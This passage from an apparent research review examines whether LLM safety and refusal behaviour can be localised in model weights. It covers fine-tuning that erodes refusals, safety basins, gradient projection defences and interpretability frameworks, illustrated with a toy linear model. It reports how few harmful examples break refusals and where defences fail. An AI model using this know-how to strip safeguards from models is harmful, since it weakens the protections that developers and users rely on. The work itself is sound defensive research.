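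With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was higher for bad advice and explicitly harmful data than for harmless data. It did not clearly distinguish the risky Alpaca examples from harmless data, although training on those examples raised the Llama model's harmfulness to 3.70. This failure is important because a warning would be most useful for data that looks harmless. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide.

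Even where the score works, it doesn't test the theory's distinctive claim. It uses the weight change from a completed training run, so it can't show whether the weights entered the sensitive subspace immediately or bent into it later. For the same reason, it cannot assess a dataset before training, as the paper suggests it could. The coupling $\gamma$ and the exponent 4 remain unmeasured. Springer and colleagues call the second-order calculation computationally prohibitive, and the full matrix $H$ would be. But the condition needs only the product $Hg$, which two gradient calculations can approximate:

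$$Hg \approx \frac{g(\theta^*+hg)-g(\theta^*)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$. Saving a model frequently during early training and measuring $\ell$ each time would test the exponent.

In the closest available measurement of a training path, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions. They tracked how far its weights moved along "danger" directions, which they obtained by training copies of the model on harmful data. The drift was fast at first and then slowed, whereas drift that grows as $t^2$ should speed up. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast phase, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. This result doesn't refute the theory, because the danger directions are not the sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix and the theory covers only the start of training. The late drop in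 safety also fits a simpler explanation, in which refusals hold until the accumulated change crosses a threshold.

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) dispute the broader idea that fine-tuning inevitably harms safety. They found that poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps often caused the damage, and that better choices brought the share of unsafe responses down from 16%. This is compatible with the fourth-power law, under which halving the effective training time cuts the early safety loss to a sixteenth. "Inevitable" in the theorem means only that the loss is above zero, and a very small loss may never change an answer.

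### Flat before fine-tuning, sharp after it

Later measurements complicate the view that alignment is a sharp, narrow structure. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also used Fisher matrices, with refusals as the safety answers and science questions for comparison. In the baseline model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety, compared with 27% for science. Both matrices came from 100 examples, so sample size does not explain the difference. It could be partly because refusals are worded alike, while answers to science questions vary.

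Safety training then reduced the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, making the aligned model flatter than the one it came from. This may be because the model became more likely to refuse. If a model refuses with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the score behind that probability is $1-p$, and this type of Fisher matrix averages squared gradients. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore reduces the squared gradient from 0.01 to 0.0001.

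After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest safety eigenvalue in the last layer's MLP down matrix rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Most middle layers stayed flat. The paper concludes that the routing step described earlier, to which it attributes lost refusals, runs through the late MLP. This claim about location rests on measurement, not a theorem. The increase could also be a symptom of lost refusals. By the same calculation, a fall in $p$ from 0.99 to 0.967 would multiply the squared gradient by 11, so a model that has begun to lose its refusals should look sharper for that reason alone. This would not explain why the change is concentrated in the last layers.

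The paper supports its conclusion by copying internal vectors between the aligned and fine-tuned models, and it identifies the last layer as the dominant cause. But replacing the entire vector after the last layer almost determines the next token, because the only steps left are a normalisation and the conversion to token scores. Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning updates generally overlapped most with the sensitive directions in the query and key matrices, so the two Fisher studies do not agree on a location either.

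### Bounds on the trade-off between safety and capability

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, take a different approach. They put limits on the damage without describing where in the model it occurs. Their first case is a developer who mixes safety examples into fine-tuning and minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \kappa\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

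where $\kappa$ sets the weight given to safety. The developer may not have the original safety data and may have to use a substitute. The safety gap, meaning how far the model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible value, is then at most of order $1/\kappa$ plus terms that grow with the mismatch between the substitute and the original. The corresponding gap on the new task satisfies

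$$G_{\text{task}} \le \kappa \sum_{x\ \text{in both}} q(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\text{safe answers to } x \,\Vert\, \text{task answers to } x\bigr),$$

where $q(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$ in the safety data and the sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. If the only shared prompt makes up 1% of the safety data, its divergence is 2 and $\kappa = 0.5$, the task gap is at most 0.01.

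If the datasets share no prompts, the bound on the task gap is zero however large $\kappa$ is. The developer could then make $\kappa$ very large and lose almost no safety, apart from the mismatch. Under these assumptions, refusing harmful requests does not conflict with learning school mathematics. This follows from assuming that the model can represent the target answers for every prompt, so that learning one answer never requires giving up another. The theory therefore leaves out interference through shared weights. For fine-tuning without safety data, $\kappa$ is zero and the safety bound is infinite, so the result does not explain why harmless training alone weakens refusals.

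The second case keeps the weights within a distance $r$ of the aligned model. The safety gap can then grow by at most $L_s r$, where $L_s$ is the maximum rate at which the average log-probability of the safety answers can change in that neighbourhood. A companion result guarantees a minimum improvement on the new task that does not depend on $r$. This can't hold when $r$ is very small, because the weights can't change enough to produce that improvement. The result needs the further condition that the neighbourhood is large enough for a full gradient step.

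All four theorems give upper bounds on gaps, so they can guarantee that a method loses no more than a certain amount. Proving that a trade-off is unavoidable would require lower bounds. None of the theorems identifies specific weights, and $L_s$ applies equally to every direction.

The experiments are also less about safety than the title suggests. Chen, Shen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset, and treated this as alignment. They then measured losses on Orca and on the new task, but did not test any harmful requests. As the theory predicts, the task gap was smallest for code data, which overlaps little with Orca, but this result would apply equally to any two skills.

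*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a related pattern from experiments, in which models stayed safer when their alignment data differed more from the later fine-tuning data, with harmfulness scores up to 10.33% lower. This study measured the loss of safety, while the theorem on overlapping prompts bounds performance on the task.

### The safety basin

An earlier account described the region around an aligned model instead of the path that training takes through it. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each version answered. Refusals held steady within a region around the original weights, which they called a "safety basin", and then dropped almost all at once as the changes grew larger. Performance on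 ordinary knowledge questions peaked at the original weights and declined gradually.

The VISAGE score averages a model's margin of safety over random changes of up to half the length of each layer's weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B, another chat model, scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the Llama model answered 85% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89%. The model with the higher score did remain safer, but two models and a gap of four points are weak evidence that the score predicts how well safety survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples broke the safety of both models, while adding 100 safe examples kept their rates of answering harmful requests at 0.2% and 1.3%.

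The basin is of little use for finding where fine-tuning is dangerous, because random changes to the weights almost never point in a particular sensitive direction. If 100 of 7 billion directions are sensitive, a random change has to be about 8,400 times as long as a change made directly along them to move the weights equally far in those directions. A model can therefore have a wide basin in random directions and a very narrow one in the direction that training takes. The step shape may also come partly from the scoring method, since counting refusal phrases turns a gradual fall in the probability of refusal into a sudden switch from "safe" to "unsafe". Peng and colleagues also plotted safety along the line from the aligned to the fine-tuned weights, which shows that training moves the model out of the basin but not why.

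Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, added a preferred direction to the basin. They report that moving a model's weights along the difference between the aligned and base models largely preserves safety, whereas moving them at right angles to it does not. Penalising the second kind of movement during fine-tuning reduced harmful behaviour by up to 7.60%. An earlier version, *AsFT* (2025), formally defines the basin as the set of bounded weight changes along two random directions that keep a harm score below a threshold. Any model whose score varies smoothly and starts below the threshold has such a region. The definition therefore describes a set of safe models without identifying which of their weights matter.

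### Removing conflicting gradients

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) find that the gradients from safety examples lie in a low-rank subspace, that those from task examples spread over many more dimensions, and that the two often point in partly opposite directions. They can estimate the dominant safety direction from a single safety example. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) also reports that the gradient from one general refusal closely matches the average over a full safety dataset.

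Zhang and colleagues remove the parts of a task update that conflict with this subspace. With one safety direction $(0,1)$ and a task update of $(3,-1)$, their method would keep $(3,0)$. They prove that training still converges on the task and that the drift in safety is bounded. The theorem concerns a training procedure, and the low-rank subspace is again a set of directions, not of weights.

Their finding seems to conflict with the Alignment Instability Condition, which assumes that task gradients initially have almost no component along the safety directions. If the gradients oppose each other from the start, safety loss should grow as $t^2$ even without curvature. Experiments in *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggest that safety can erode without this opposition too. Harmless examples chosen for high conflict, for low conflict or at random all weakened refusals to a similar degree. In the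 worst case, a model went from answering almost no harmful requests to answering 85.7% of them.

Springer and colleagues argue that projecting updates away from the sensitive directions fails because the curvature of the training loss bends the path back towards them. This is true of a projection applied only to the first step. But if the safety loss is $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, removing the $y$ component of every update keeps $y$ at zero, however strongly the training loss curves.

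Projecting the sensitive direction out of every update can still fail if that direction changes during training. With the safety loss $\tfrac12\lambda(y+cx^2/2)^2$, holding $y$ at zero while $x$ grows from zero to $t$ produces a safety loss of $\lambda c^2t^4/8$. At $t=0.4$, with $\lambda = 100$ and $c = 1$, that is 0.32, compared with 0.0005 for unrestricted training, so the projection causes the damage. Recalculating the sensitive direction at each step would avoid this. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach and colleagues, 2026) instead uses second-order information after training to make harmful answers less likely while preserving performance on the new task. The method reduced harmful responses in tests on several model families, but it is a repair and does not establish where the damage was.

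### A theorem about location, in another space

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves a theorem about finding safety in a model. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. The paper assumes that $r$ of these features behave differently for safe refusals and harmful answers, and defines the safety subspace as the span of their directions. If $P_U$ projects onto an estimated subspace and $P_S$ onto the true one, the error is $\lVert P_U-P_S\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The paper proves that a search using the separated features can make this error arbitrarily small, while the error of a search in the original vectors, where features are mixed together, can't fall below a fixed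 positive value.

The theorem shows how to recover the span of a fixed set of safety features, but it assumes, without proving, that aligned models have such a set. The subspace also lies in the space of internal vectors, and, as explained earlier, a direction in that space does not determine which weights produce it.

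## What a theory linking safety to parameters must establish

A theorem that ties safety to the weights themselves would have to meet six requirements.

1. It must state which prompts it covers, because a region that controls refusals on one kind of prompt may not matter on another.
2. Rewriting the weights without changing the function must not move the region, because otherwise the theorem describes a choice of coordinates.
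3. It must give bounds in both directions. A stated change to the region must lower safety by at least some amount, and changes elsewhere must lower it by at most some smaller amount. Otherwise the region could be irrelevant, or freezing it could be useless.
4. The bounds must hold for weight changes as large as those made by deletion and fine-tuning, because gradients are reliable only for small ones.
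5. They must hold along a training path, because training can change which weights matter.
6. The theorem must predict something that a measurement could contradict, because a search returns a region for any model.

A theory linking safety to parameters must state which prompts it covers, and those prompts must include harmless requests. *SafeEvo* (2026) extracted circuits with under 1% of the parameters from base models that refused 15–48% of harmful requests, and each circuit refused every harmful request in a new test set. A circuit that refuses everything would get the same result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* adds that ablations support claims about an average effect over a set of prompts, but claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt remain largely unverifiable.

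### The form of the theorem

Let $S_X(\theta)$ be the share of harmful requests in a range $X$ that the model refuses. Let $r(\theta)$ be the list of numbers that defines the region. For a set of frozen weights, $r$ simply lists their values, but it can also list products of weights, such as the entries of $W_VW_O$. For every $\theta'$ within a distance $\rho$ of the aligned weights $\theta$, the theorem would state that

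$$r(\theta') = r(\theta)\ \Rightarrow\ S_X(\theta') \ge S_X(\theta)-\delta,$$
$$r(\theta') \in C\ \Rightarrow\ S_X(\theta') \le S_X(\theta)-a,$$

with $a > \delta$. The first line says that protecting the region protects safety, and the second that damaging the region damages safety. $C$ is a stated set of damaged values, such as all zeros. The second line can't cover every change to the region, because some changes strengthen refusals. If $g$ rewrites the weights without changing the function, then $r(g\theta)$ must equal $r(\theta)$, and the way of measuring $\rho$ must not depend on the rewriting either.

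The theorem is trivially satisfied if $r$ lists every weight, because freezing the whole model preserves refusals. A useful version must also show that the model can still learn new tasks while the weights in $r$ stay fixed.

### A model small enough to check

Take a two-layer linear model whose input is a pair $x = (h, t)$, where $h$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and $t$ is a number between −1 and 1 that describes the topic. A 2 by 2 matrix $A$ turns the input into two hidden numbers, $u = Ax$. The model computes a refusal score $z = b\cdot u$ and a task answer $y = c\cdot u$, and refuses if $z > 0.5$. Altogether it has eight weights. Start with

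$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=(1,0),\qquad c=(0,1),$$

so that $z = h$ and $y = t$. The model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one.

The refusal score depends on the weights only through $w = A^\top b$, because $z = w_1h + w_2t$. On harmful requests its lowest value is $w_1 - |w_2|$, which is 1 at the start. Here is how four candidate regions fare:

| Region | Does setting it to zero end refusals? | Does fixing it preserve refusals? |
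|---|---|---|
| the weight $b_1$ | yes | no, if $A_{11}$ falls to 0.4 |
| $A_{11}$ and $b_1$ | yes | no, if $A_{12}$ rises to 0.6 |
| all of $A$ and $b$ (six weights) | yes | yes |
| the two numbers in $w$ | yes | yes |

A deletion search would return the second candidate, since $A_{11}$ and $b_1$ are the only weights that end refusals when deleted individually. If training then raises $A_{12}$ to 0.6, the score on harmful requests becomes $1 + 0.6t$. The model still refuses at $t = 0$ but complies at $t = -1$, so a test set of prompts with $t$ near zero would miss the failure.

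The last candidate satisfies the theorem with $\delta = 0$ and no limit on $\rho$, because any change that keeps $w$ fixed keeps every refusal score fixed. Halving $w$ ends all refusals, so $a = 1$. Replacing $A$ with $MA$ and $b$ with $M^{-\top}b$ leaves $w$ unchanged, since $M$ cancels. With $w$ fixed, the model can still learn any linear task, for instance by training $c$ alone. But in a linear model $w$ is the whole refusal function, so the theorem comes close to the tautology that refusals survive if they don't change. For the theorem to be informative about a transformer, $r$ would have to be much simpler than the behaviour it protects.

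The linear model also shows why the training path needs its own requirement. Consider a second copy with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=(1,0),\qquad c=(1,1).$$

Its hidden numbers are $h$ and $t-h$, so again $z = h$ and $y = t$. The two copies give identical outputs on every input. Now fine-tune both on harmless requests only, with $4t$ as the new right answer. Let $\alpha$ be the second column of $A$, which carries the topic, and let $e = 4 - c\cdot\alpha$ be the remaining error. Up to a constant factor, gradient flow gives

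$$\dot\alpha = e\,c,\qquad \dot c = e\,\alpha,\qquad \dot w_2 = e\,(b\cdot c).$$

In the first copy, $b\cdot c$ stays at zero throughout training, so $w$ never changes. In the second copy, $b\cdot c$ starts at 1, and training ends with $w \approx (1, 0.63)$. The second copy then complies with harmful requests whenever $t$ is below about −0.80, or 10% of them if $t$ is spread evenly.

The two copies had the same function and the same $w$, and were trained on the same harmless data, but only one lost refusals. No quantity that depends only on the function can predict which one. Holding $w$ fixed works in both copies, so a theorem about protection can ignore the difference between them. A theorem that predicts the damage from ordinary fine-tuning has to include the optimiser and something like $b\cdot c$, which measures how much the two outputs share hidden directions. Computing $b\cdot c$ before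 training and predicting which copy will degrade would give such a theorem a test it could fail.

### Parameter decomposition

Of the existing frameworks, parameter decomposition works most directly with weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_cV_c^\top,$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors, and looks for pieces of which each input needs only a few. Attribution-based parameter decomposition came first, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe it as impractical because of its computational cost and its sensitivity to settings. Their stochastic version shrinks the supposedly unneeded pieces by random amounts and checks that the output survives.

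The 2026 successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues), requires that every set of pieces containing the important ones be enough to reproduce the output. It tests this by searching for the combination of unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. Removing all the unimportant pieces at once is a weaker test. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a refusal score and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the stricter rule counts both as important.

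This is the closest any of the four frameworks comes to an upper bound on the effect of everything outside a region. The pieces can also be carried over when the weights are rewritten. If $W_V$ is a sum of pieces $U_cV_c^\top$, then $W_VM$ is a sum of pieces $U_c(M^\top V_c)^\top$, and removing a piece has the same effect in either version, although a new search might not find the same pieces.

The largest language model Bushnaq and colleagues studied has four layers and 67 million weights. They split its 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used, and an average token position needed 205. When they randomly shrank the unneeded pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. When they instead searched for a damaging combination of pieces to remove, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3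 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but a safety guarantee would need a bound on the damage that holds however long the search continues.

They used the pieces to manually edit the model's predictions about emotions. They report no result on refusals, which a small base model would rarely produce. The method tests only what happens when pieces shrink towards zero, but fine-tuning can enlarge a piece, reverse its sign or add a new piece.

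### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Let $K(\Delta)$ be the average KL divergence between a model's predictions before and after a weight change $\Delta$. The volume of weight changes that keep $K$ below a small number $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the data determine all $d$ weights, then $\lambda = d/2$, and each direction in which the weights can change without affecting the predictions lowers it. For two weights that matter only through their sum, with $K = (\Delta_1+\Delta_2)^2$, the allowed changes form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is ½.

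Smooth rewritings of the weights don't change $\lambda$, which is an advantage over SNIP or Wanda. But $\lambda$ counts constraints without measuring how much they matter. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of an output with mean $s\theta$ and unit variance, where training has set $\theta$ to 1. Here $\lambda$ is ½ for every positive $s$, but deleting $\theta$ produces a divergence of $s^2/2$, which is 0.005 for $s = 0.1$ and 50 for $s = 10$. So $\lambda$ can't provide the lower bound in the theorem. It also doesn't distinguish the two linear copies, since two constraints on refusal give $\lambda = 1$ in both.

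Ji and colleagues tested whether this geometry agrees with deletion experiments in Pythia-1B on the task of closing nested brackets. At 154 points during training, they compared changes in each component's total curvature with changes in the effect of removing it. The median correlation over 144 components was 0.51, although much of it came from a trend that all components shared. At the end of training, the rankings of components by estimated $\lambda$ and by deletion effect had a correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Redundancy remained a problem in the first layer, where changes in the summed curvature of the eight attention heads tracked changes in the sum of their individual removal effects (0.71) but not in the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

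Researchers have estimated the coefficient for larger models, but without an independently known mechanism to compare it with. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that estimates across the Pythia family, whose models have up to 6.9 billion weights according to Ji and colleagues, closely track how well a model compresses.

A second tool from the same theory, the susceptibility, concerns training data. It measures how the average of some quantity $\phi$, taken over weights near the trained ones, responds when the data mixture shifts slightly:

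$$\chi(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\phi,\ \Delta L\bigr],$$

where $\Delta L$ is the difference between the losses on the new data and the old. If the nearby weights that do well on the new data also have a high $\phi$, the shift raises $\phi$. *Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to separate known groups of attention heads in a transformer with 3 million weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of responses in a 14-million-weight model, and the clusters stayed coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion. *Patterning* (2026) ran the calculation backwards, choosing training data that would speed up or delay the formation of a circuit.

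The result closest to safety comes from a reward model, which scores answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model to reduce its preference for long, heavily formatted answers. The preference weakened, but accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points on one set of prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. They traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs that ranked a much longer answer above a short refusal. Restoring the normal weight of those pairs reduced the fall to 13.3 points.

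Wang and colleagues tested this causal account of a safety-related behaviour in a way that could have refuted it, but the account attributes the behaviour to training examples rather than weights. The reweighting was also too strong for the linear theory to guarantee its effect, and they treat its success as an empirical finding. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also points out that susceptibilities describe an average over weights near the current ones, not what the network does when training continues.

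### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction asks when a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a network. For refusals, the algorithm might be "decide whether the request is harmful, and refuse if it is". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop the general theory. In its basic form, a map $\tau$ translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables, and the description is faithful if intervening and translating can happen in either order:

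$$\tau\bigl(N_i(x)\bigr) = A_{\omega(i)}(x).$$

Here $N_i(x)$ is the network's state on input $x$ after an intervention $i$, and $A_{\omega(i)}(x)$ is the algorithm's state after the corresponding intervention. In practice, researchers copy an internal value from one prompt to another and measure how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that this score depends only on the algorithm's output, not on its variables or structure.

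If $\tau$ can be arbitrarily complicated, the condition can't fail, so meeting it would give us no information about refusals. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. They also trained flexible maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. For the name task described earlier, the maps reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

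Restricting $\tau$ to linear maps makes it possible for the test to fail again. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had been fully trained. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports the restriction by noting that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but anyone relying on it in a theorem would have to state it as a condition and check that it holds for refusals.

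Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues with bringing these methods to large language models in 2023, when they studied the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. Geiger and colleagues count activation steering as a form of causal abstraction, so the experiments on refusal and harmfulness directions also belong to this framework and are its main results on safety.

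All of these results describe a model's states while its weights stay fixed. In both linear copies, the first hidden number is $h$, and if it is replaced with its value on another prompt, the copy refuses exactly when it would refuse that other prompt. The abstraction is perfect in both copies, yet one of them loses refusals during harmless training.

### Compact proofs

A compact proof uses an understanding of a model's mechanism to show that its performance is at least a certain value over a whole range of inputs, in far fewer steps than running the model on each input. In the linear model, $z = w_1 + w_2t \ge w_1 - |w_2|$ on harmful requests, so comparing $w_1 - |w_2|$ with 0.5 covers infinitely many requests. The proof also shows that the model still refuses every harmful request if each entry of $w$ changes by less than 0.25.

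Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 for one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. These were not language models, and the work does not address safety. But it has the logical form that the theorem must have, because it covers every input in the range and gives a number that a counterexample would refute.

Scaling such a proof up to a large model is hard because small errors multiply across layers. If the bound for each layer is too loose by a factor of 1.5, the bound for 32 layers is too loose by a factor of about 430,000. The range of inputs is also a problem. A list of 400 harmful requests requires no proof, since researchers can run the model on all 400. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{510}$ prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody has a formal definition of which are harmful. A proof could instead cover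 prompts on which some internal quantity exceeds a threshold, but the link between that quantity and harm would still rest on experiments.

A bound on performance also doesn't identify a region $R$ of the weights. To do so, the proof would have to hold for all values of the weights outside $R$, and a separate argument would have to show that damage to $R$ matters.

| Framework | Survives rewriting of the weights | Bounds on safety | Large weight changes | Training path |
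|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | largely | testable, but not proved | shrinking and removal only | no |
| Singular learning theory | yes for $\lambda$, no for practical estimates | none | no | no |
| Causal abstraction | yes, if $\tau$ can be any invertible linear map | none for weights | no | no |
| Compact proofs | yes | upper bound on damage only | if the proof includes them | no |

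The Alignment Instability Condition addresses the training path, but only its beginning. It might be possible to combine frameworks, for example by using parameter decomposition to propose $r$ and a compact proof to bound the effect of changes elsewhere. Doing this in a network with 67 million weights would already be a substantial result.

### Whether exact localisation is too hard to compute

One objection is that no theory can identify exact regions because finding them takes too much computation. Méloux and colleagues cite Adolfi and colleagues for the claim that listing every circuit in a complex model is computationally intractable.

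Suppose a model has many pathways that each support refusal, and each pathway fails if either of its two weights is deleted. To end refusals, an experimenter has to delete at least one weight from every pathway. Finding the smallest such set of weights is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with the number of weights. Checking all subsets of 50 weights would take about $10^{15}$ tests.

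Most purposes don't require the smallest region, however. In this example, an experimenter could delete every weight, then restore them one at a time, deleting a weight again if refusals return. After one test per weight, restoring any one of the weights still deleted would bring refusals back. That set may be far larger than the smallest one. If one weight belongs to 100 pathways, each with a different partner, deleting the shared weight is enough, but the procedure might end with the 100 partners deleted instead. With a list of the pathways, the experimenter could do better by repeatedly picking an intact pathway and deleting both its weights. The chosen pathways share no weights, and any solution must break each of them, so the result is at most twice the smallest size.

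Nobody has such a list for a language model, and real components can oppose refusal as well as support it. Still, hardness results concern the worst case over all possible networks, and trained networks may be easier. In the linear model, finding $w$ takes one matrix multiplication. The objection rules out a theory that promises the exact smallest region in any network, but not one that gives an approximate region with a known margin of error under checkable conditions.

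Checking the upper bound could be the harder computation, because it concerns every possible change outside the region. An exact answer may not be feasible, but a guarantee needs only a limit that is never too optimistic. Making that limit tight enough to be useful will probably be difficult, because errors compound across layers.

### Whether engineers need a theory

A pragmatist can reply that developers need interventions that work, and that tests can show this without any theory. Doctors, for example, used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. In fine-tuning tests, penalising changes to the first few tokens and training only the least sensitive weights each preserved most refusals, and neither method depended on a theorem about where safety is located in the model.

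This argument is strong for a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. If refusals persist in all of 300 training runs on independently chosen customer datasets, the company can be 95% confident that training on such datasets removes refusals less than about 1% of the time. Statistical guarantees can also replace some of what a theory would provide. Asiaee proposes certificates for causal claims that remain valid no matter when the experimenter stops testing.

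But these guarantees cover only data chosen in the same way as the test data, and an attacker looks for a dataset that the tests left out. When Lee and colleagues froze early layers, the defence failed at 25 harmful examples, and an evaluation that stopped at 10 would not have revealed this. A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, even if someone finds a dataset that breaks the safeguard, so the case for a theory is strongest for open models.

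Even a partial theory could reduce the testing developers need to do. In the linear example, both copies pass every test of their outputs, and only $b\cdot c$ distinguishes the one that will lose refusals. If researchers found a similar quantity for transformers, a developer could measure it before fine-tuning and concentrate the tests on the models most at risk.
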